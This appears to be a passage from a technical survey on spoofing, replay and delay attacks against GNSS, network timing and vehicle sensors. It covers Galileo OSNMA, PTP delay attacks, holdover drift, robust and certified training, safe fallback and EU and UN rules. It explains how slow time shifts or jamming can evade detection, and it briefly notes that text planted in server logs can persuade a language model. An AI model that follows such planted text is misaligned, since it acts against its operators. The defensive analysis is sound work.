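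Retraining a model to resist one attack can weaken it against another. In the ATLAS study, a detector with an added memory of surfaces missed slightly fewer hidden vehicles but accepted more phantoms. A team that tested only attacks that hide vehicles would have counted the change as a success.

### Failures in mixed systems

Most vehicles and control rooms contain both kinds of system, so a false input has to get past a rule and a model. The chance that both miss it is

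P(rule misses it) × P(model misses it, given that the rule did)

The residual test misses all false grid data of the form Hc, so the first factor is 1. The neural network that Li and colleagues trained caught nearly all ordinary attacks of this kind, but it missed most of them when the attacker also designed the readings to fool the network. A second check therefore gives much less protection against an attacker who has prepared for both checks.

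A rule-based check can also let through a small error that a learned model then amplifies. In shared vehicle perception, the PosePert attack shifted a neighbouring car's position by an amount that the geometric CAD check usually tolerated. The shift still led the victim car's prediction software to expect a lane change, and the car often braked unnecessarily.

In both FusionRipper and DejaVu, an explicit check approves bad data before it reaches the planner or detector. The Kalman filter in FusionRipper accepts a false position and passes it on with a small variance, while DejaVu involves a pairing rule that accepts scans and images from different moments. Counting a resulting crash only as a neural network failure would hide the earlier error.

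The learned part can sometimes correct the rule instead. In tests, for example, the VirConv-L detector still found most cars when its lidar scan was out of date. AION compares the contents of images and scans, so it can detect many mismatches that a limit on timestamps cannot. However, a script with a fixed list of actions is safer against text planted in server logs, because the script doesn't respond to a persuasive explanation that a language model may follow.

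Whether a failure is visible also depends on how the parts are connected. A timing receiver may report spoofing in its status messages, as the newest one did in the laboratory tests, but a grid forecaster downstream receives only measurements with plausible timestamps unless the software passes the warning on.

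## Authentication, backup clocks, robust training and safe fallback

Each defence against false timing, sensor or network data proves something fairly narrow. A valid signature on a satellite's navigation message, for example, shows who wrote the message but not whether it arrived on time.

### What Galileo's signatures prove

Galileo protects its open navigation message with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The satellites broadcast each key only after the data it protects:

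1. The operator prepares a long chain of secret keys. Applying a hash function (a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse) to any key gives the key before it in the chain. The operator signs the first key with an ordinary digital signature.
2. A satellite sends navigation data with a tag, a short code calculated from the data and a key that is still secret.
3. At least 30 seconds later, the satellite broadcasts that key.
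4. The receiver applies the hash function to the key and checks that this leads back to a key it has already verified.
5. The receiver recalculates the tag from the data and the key. If the two tags match, it accepts the data as authentic.

Anyone can forge tags with a key once it is public, as *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (2024) explains, so the receiver needs its own clock to check that a tag arrived before its key was published. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) require that clock to be within 15 seconds of Galileo's time. A receiver whose clock is off by up to 165 seconds can still use special tags whose keys are published five minutes later. If the clock is off by more than that, the receiver must not use OSNMA.

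Suppose an attacker rebroadcasts Galileo's signals ten microseconds late. The data, tag and key are all delayed by the same amount, so the key still arrives after the tag and steps 4 and 5 still succeed. The clock check also passes, because it allows an error of 15 seconds. The receiver accepts the message as authentic, although every distance it measures is three kilometres too long.

A receiver should reject a recording of yesterday's Galileo signals, because the time in the message is a day behind the receiver's clock. The attacks in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* avoid this check by also shifting the receiver's clock. In one version, the attacker sets the clock to the time of the recording. In another, the attacker forges signals with valid OSNMA data for a chosen place and time.

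A receiver's clock can also lose its independence without such an attack. The European Union's guidelines warn that the time a receiver calculates from authenticated data is not itself authenticated. If the receiver corrects its clock with that time and then uses the clock to check the next message, it is partly checking the signal against itself.

*OSNMA*, by Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy, reports a field test at the 2023 Jammertest. The prototype raised an alarm whenever the spoofer made up navigation data or OSNMA bits. When the spoofer rebroadcast genuine signals, the prototype reported the messages it could check as authentic, even though the position was false. The paper notes that OSNMA still limits such an attacker, because a receiver with a running clock could notice a delay of more than a few milliseconds. Authentication was available 99.87 per cent of the time on an open rooftop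 but less than 79 per cent among the tall buildings of central Calgary. All three authors work for Hexagon, which makes GNSS receivers.

OSNMA has been operational since 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU must have a tachograph (a recorder of driving times) that supports OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The service does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming, according to the same article. OSNMA verifies only the message, so the European Commission (2025) overstated what it does when it announced that receivers could verify the origin of the signal.

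Galileo is also testing a Signal Authentication Service, which authenticates distance measurements. The satellites encrypt one of the codes that receivers use for these measurements. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, a server publishes sections of this code online, encrypted again with OSNMA keys that are released later. A receiver can store the incoming signal, wait for the key, decrypt the matching section and look for it in the stored signal. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* reports the first positions obtained this way, from five satellites on 16 September 2026. Validation is due in 2027, before the service becomes operational. An attacker cannot generate the encrypted code in advance but could still rebroadcast it, so a receiver would need a good clock or a suitable antenna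 to detect a delay of a few microseconds.

### Antennas and cockpit warnings

Satellites are spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its signals from one place. Two antennas can reveal the difference. If they are a distance D apart and a signal arrives at an angle θ to the line between them, its wave is shifted from one antenna to the other by

360° · D · cos θ / λ

where λ is the wavelength, about 19 centimetres on the main civil frequency. With antennas 9.5 centimetres apart, a satellite at 30 degrees causes a shift of 156 degrees and one at 90 degrees causes none. False signals from a single transmitter at 60 degrees all have the same shift of 90 degrees. This test doesn't depend on the message or on a clock, so it also works on genuine signals that someone rebroadcasts.

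A larger antenna array can reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a transmitter, which helps against both spoofing and jamming. But it takes up more space, and an attacker with transmitters in several places is harder to suppress. Military Aerospace's *UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía explores LEO satellite signals for GPS-denied drone navigation* describes a project to steer narrow antenna beams towards communication satellites. The researchers expect this to resist jamming and spoofing better than ordinary GNSS antennas, but still have to test it.

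No receiver that resists jamming and spoofing is yet qualified for commercial aviation, according to ESA's *Jamming/Spoofing Event Recognition System (JASPER)*. JASPER is a German project to develop a warning device for the Airbus A320, based on a flight-tested receiver from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The crew would carry the device as loose equipment alongside the existing receivers. Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* reports that the developers presented the first-phase results on 22 October 2026. Warnings would appear on the electronic flight bag, the device on which pilots read charts and documents. DLR's *CoSAA* describes a similar app that works with a small extra receiver.

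With such a warning, a crew could recognize that a terrain alarm at cruising altitude is probably false. But the terrain warning system and the flight computer would still receive the false position, so the crew would have to work around both systems.

### Why signed network time can be late

Most computers on the internet set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). Its security extension, Network Time Security (NTS), lets a client and a server agree on secret keys over an encrypted connection. Each reply then carries a code calculated from its contents and a key, and repeats a random number from the request. An attacker without the key can't alter a reply undetected or pass off an old one as new.

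PTP has had an optional authentication field since the 2019 version of its standard. Authentication would stop an outsider from using false announcements to become the master clock, as the attacker did in the DejaVu testbed, but it would not stop a compromised device that holds a valid key.

Authentication also can't prevent someone from holding a message back. Suppose two clocks agree exactly and messages take 2 milliseconds in each direction. An attacker delays the master's messages by 1 millisecond. By the usual PTP formula, the follower calculates its own error as

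(3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5 milliseconds

and sets its correct clock back by half a millisecond. Every signature still verifies, because no message has changed.

The delay does lengthen the round trip, which the follower can calculate from the same four timestamps:

R = (t2 − t1) + (t4 − t3) = 5 milliseconds instead of 4

The difference between the two clocks cancels out in this sum. If the follower knows the shortest possible round trip, Rₘᵢₙ, the delay can have caused an error of at most

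(R − Rₘᵢₙ) / 2

which is 0.5 milliseconds here. Narula and Humphreys (2018), in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, proved that every one-way method of sending time, including GNSS, is vulnerable to replay. Two-way methods can be secure if they meet certain conditions, including a round-trip time known in advance, but standard PTP did not meet them. A follower that learned its normal round trip while an attacker was already delaying messages would have the wrong baseline.

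A client can limit the damage from added delay by comparing time estimates over several network paths. Even if it doesn't know its shortest round trip, it can assume that its true clock error lies within half a round trip of each estimate. Suppose its clock is correct. On a normal path with a 4-millisecond round trip, the estimate is 0 and the range runs from −2 to 2 milliseconds. If an attacker adds 20 milliseconds in one direction on an otherwise identical path, the estimate there becomes 10 milliseconds and the range runs from −2 to 22. The two estimates disagree, which exposes the delay, and the ranges overlap only between −2 and 2. This doesn't help if both paths pass through the same switch and the attacker delays everything there. A client with only two servers also can't tell which one is false if their ranges don't overlap.

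OSNMA receivers need such a trusted time source too, and *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) adapts NTS for them.

### How long a clock can run alone

If a device trusts neither satellite nor network time, it depends on its own oscillator. An oscillator's fractional frequency error y is the difference between its actual and nominal frequency, divided by the nominal frequency. If y is constant, the clock error after a time t is

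Δt = y · t

A clock with an error of 1 part in 10¹¹ drifts by 0.86 microseconds over the 86,400 seconds in a day. The table compares this clock and one 100 times worse against two limits, the 1.5 microseconds allowed for a 5G base station and the 26.5 microseconds at which a PMU reaches its error limit at 60 hertz.

| Constant frequency error | Drift per day | Time to reach 1.5 µs | Time to reach 26.5 µs |
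|---|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 10¹¹ | 0.86 µs | 42 hours | 31 days |
| 1 part in 10⁹ | 86 µs | 25 minutes | 7.4 hours |

These times assume that the clock starts out correct and its frequency stays constant. If the frequency error instead grows steadily at a rate a, the clock error is

Δt = y₀ · t + ½ · a · t²

A clock whose frequency is initially off by 1 part in 10¹¹ accumulates 26.5 microseconds of error in about 7 days if the frequency error grows by the same amount each day, compared with about 31 days if it stays constant.

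Starting holdover late is even worse. Suppose a disciplined oscillator has been following a spoofed signal that gains 10 nanoseconds every second, so it now has a frequency error of 1 part in 10⁸. If the device detects the spoofing and enters holdover without correcting that error, its clock continues to gain 864 microseconds a day.

### Checking GNSS time against other clocks

Spanghero and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Time-based GNSS attack detection*, compared a receiver's time with time from network servers and onboard oscillators. They used two identical devices, one receiving genuine signals and the other receiving a mixture of genuine and false signals fed in by cable. The network sources were NTP and NTS servers and Roughtime, which provides coarse but digitally signed time.

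| Change in GNSS time | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump well above 5 milliseconds | Roughtime | detected |
| Sudden jump of 5 milliseconds | Roughtime | missed |
| Sudden jump of 5 milliseconds | several NTP/NTS servers | detected |
| Gradual shift to 150 microseconds | several NTP/NTS servers | detected once GNSS time left the range on which the servers agreed |
| Gradual shift of 30 nanoseconds a second | onboard oscillators | detected |
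| Gradual shift of less than 10 nanoseconds a second | all of the above | can escape |

A slow shift in GNSS time can do serious damage. At 10 nanoseconds a second, the error reaches 26.5 microseconds after 44 minutes, but takes more than four hours to reach 150 microseconds, the size of the gradual shift that the servers detected. An attacker who shifts the time at just below that rate could therefore push a PMU past its limit more than three hours before the network check detects the shift.

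To detect such slow attacks, Spanghero and Papadimitratos suggest comparing the time elapsed on each clock over 1, 10 and 100 seconds. Over 100 seconds, a shift of 10 nanoseconds a second adds up to a microsecond, while an oscillator with an error of 1 part in 10⁹ drifts by only a tenth of that. The oscillator's quality limits how slow an attack it can expose, because a shift of 1 nanosecond a second would look like this oscillator's own error.

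An attacker can also weaken the comparison by flooding the victim's network connection. In the tests, this made NTP and NTS much less accurate, while Roughtime kept its coarse accuracy. But Roughtime needs at least three working servers to expose a false one, and the researchers found only two reliable ones. Checking time alone cannot detect an attack that changes the position but leaves the clock correct.

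### Training with late, missing and false inputs

Engineers can make a learned system less dependent on any single input by removing, delaying or falsifying some of the inputs in its training data.

Suppose a model estimates the distance to a car as a weighted average of a lidar reading, with a typical error of 0.1 metres, and a camera estimate, with a typical error of 1 metre. The best weighting for genuine training data gives the lidar 99 per cent. If an attacker shifts the lidar reading by 10 metres, the estimate moves by 9.9 metres.

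Now suppose engineers falsify the lidar reading by 10 metres, in a random direction, in a tenth of the training examples. The lidar's best fixed weight is then only 9 per cent. The same attack moves the estimate by 0.9 metres, but the typical error on genuine data rises from 0.1 to 0.9 metres.

A neural network can do better than a fixed average, for example by using the lidar unless it differs from the camera by more than 3 metres. This preserves nearly all of the network's accuracy on genuine data, but an attacker can still shift the reading by almost 3 metres. Missing data does less harm than spoofed data, provided the software marks it as missing, because the network can learn to use the camera alone then.

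Random errors in training don't prepare a model for an attacker who looks for the most harmful one. Adversarial training searches for that error during training:

minimise over w the average of max L(f(x + δ; w), y), with δ in Δ

where w are the model's weights, L its error, x the input, y the correct answer and Δ the set of changes the attacker may make. The search is only approximate, so a stronger search may later find a change that still fools the model.

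### What a robustness certificate covers

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no change in Δ can alter the model's answer for a given input. Suppose a one-layer classifier raises an alarm when

2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 > 0

and an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1. The score can then change by at most 2 · 0.1 + 3 · 0.1 = 0.5. An alarm with a score of 0.8 is certified, while one with a score of 0.3 is not. In a deep network, software can pass such ranges from layer to layer, but they quickly become too wide to prove anything unless training keeps them narrow.

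Randomised smoothing is an alternative for larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the network's most common answer. If that answer leads by a clear margin, a small change to the input cannot alter it. The proof has a small chance of error because it relies on a sample. The table gives results from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) for ImageNet photos, and from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues' *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024) for small CIFAR-10 pictures.

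| Method | Changes covered | Correct without attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing, ImageNet | total change of up to 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Training with narrow ranges, CIFAR-10 | every colour value by up to 2 steps out of 255 | 80% | 63% |
| Training with narrow ranges, CIFAR-10 | every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 | 53% | 35% |

Ordinary networks get about 76 per cent right on ImageNet and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the loss of accuracy is large. The total change in the first row is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value, where colour values run from 0 to 1. If an attacker spread that total evenly over a typical ImageNet picture, each colour value would change by only a third of a step on a scale of 0 to 255.

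*CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compared certified training methods under equal conditions. Careful tuning improved almost all of them, but the claimed lead of the newest methods shrank considerably. The improvements were about as large as the usual gain from one method to the next, so they did not eliminate the accuracy lost to certified training.

These guarantees cover tiny changes to many values, but a late lidar scan can move every point on a passing car by more than a metre. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to covering such movement by certifying systems that combine cameras and lidar against rotations and shifts. In simulation, the certified performance of combined systems was up to 48 per cent higher than that of single-sensor systems. A late scan would need a separate certificate because it shifts moving objects in only one sensor's data.

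Engineers can test every combination of whole-frame delays on each recorded scene. If a camera and a lidar can each be up to five frames late, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. This testing does not reduce accuracy, but the results hold only for those scenes.

Taking the median of three position estimates can provide a much broader guarantee. If at most one estimate is false, the median always lies between the two genuine ones, however large the false value is. The median is usually less accurate than the best weighted average, and the guarantee fails if one false input affects two of the estimates.

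### How a system falls back and recovers

A safe fallback starts with identifying the false input without relying on it. *Secure PNT with Sensor Fusion and Machine Learning* (Bensch, Mittmann et al., 2023) describes a vehicle navigation system that does this. Once its detector flags a satellite signal, the Kalman filter stops using that signal and keeps the others. The system can also match camera images to a map, starting from a position calculated without GNSS, so a false GNSS position cannot mislead the search.

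In one test with a stationary receiver, a simulated timing attack deceived both a commercial receiver and a software receiver. The reported position moved closer to the true one when the attack began, because the false signals lacked the errors that the atmosphere normally causes. An improvement in one output is therefore not a reason to trust a signal.

The actions a system is still allowed to take depend on which inputs it has lost. The table gives possible designs for four of the systems in earlier sections.

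| Input no longer trusted | What can continue | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS time at a substation | measurements timed by the local oscillator | mark the data as unsynchronised before the clock reaches the PMU's error limit |
| GNSS position in a car | driving by lidar, cameras and wheel sensors | slow down and stop if these no longer agree |
| Reports from other cars | driving on the car's own sensors | lower speed where the view is blocked |
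| User text in server logs | read-only diagnosis | a person approves every repair |

Stopping also requires reliable data. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car whose driver doesn't take over must slow down within its lane, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping at that rate from 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) takes 7.5 seconds and 112 metres. In that time, an accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared causes a position error of only 0.3 metres, but an error of half a degree in the car's estimated direction puts it a metre to the side. The car therefore still needs a reliable camera or lidar to stay in its lane.

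A system should not trust a satellite signal again just because it has returned. SeRo Systems (2026), which sells interference monitoring, reports thousands of cases in Europe where the effects of interference persisted in aircraft, sometimes for hours. Restarting a receiver may clear false data, but it can also erase the running clock that the receiver needs to recognise a replay. A better design keeps a separate clock running, deletes the stored orbit data and waits until independent sources have agreed for some time. The limit for readmitting a signal should also be stricter than the one for rejecting it, or the system may switch back and forth between the two.

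An attacker can exploit the fallback. If robotaxis stop whenever GNSS looks suspicious, anyone with a jammer can block a street. This is a reason to disable only the functions that need the suspect input, and to stop the vehicle only when the remaining sensors can't support safe driving.

Jamming can also prepare the way for spoofing. During holdover, a device has to accept a growing difference between its own clock and the returning GNSS time:

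|t_GNSS − t_local| ≤ y · t + m

where t is the length of the outage and m a margin for normal error. With a frequency error of 1 part in 10⁹, an attacker who jams for 7.4 hours can then introduce an error of 26.5 microseconds without failing this check. With 1 part in 10¹¹, the same outage allows only 0.27 microseconds, apart from the margin. A better oscillator therefore gives the operator more time and the attacker less room. Checks that don't loosen during an outage, such as the direction of the signals, help for the same reason.

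### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which can be achieved in part through backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. Article 15 does not prescribe any test with false inputs. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance, so whether a system is tested with false time, position or sensor data depends largely on whether the provider's risk analysis includes them.

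Article 15 also leaves out much of the equipment in this field. AI safety components in electricity supply or road traffic management count as high-risk, but a recital excludes components used only for cybersecurity, which could exempt a learned spoofing detector. Cars and aircraft come under separate product laws, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly, though the European Commission has to take Article 15's requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws.

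UN Regulation No. 155 requires car manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks and to test before approval whether their security measures work. Its list of threats includes false messages from an impersonator, such as GNSS messages. The listed remedy is for the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives, but a replayed Galileo signal would pass that check. The regulation doesn't specify which false signals manufacturers must use in their tests.

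A European standard for Galileo timing receivers covers maximum holdover time, defences against jamming and spoofing, and OSNMA processing, according to the seller's summary in iTeh Standards' *Space*. Its tests include recorded and replayed signals, but laboratories often replay recordings just to repeat the same conditions, so the standard may not test resistance to replay attacks.

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Resilient PNT Conformance Framework* is voluntary guidance that defines four levels of resilience for positioning, navigation and timing (PNT) equipment. At level 1, equipment only has to recover once the threat is gone. At level 2, it must keep providing a solution during the threat, though the error may grow without limit. Level 3 limits that error, and level 4 allows no loss of performance. The framework describes these outcomes without prescribing particular test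 signals.

ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* describes hundreds of jamming, spoofing and replay attacks in live tests at the 2026 event. Neither Article 15 nor Regulation No. 155 requires anyone to take part in such tests.
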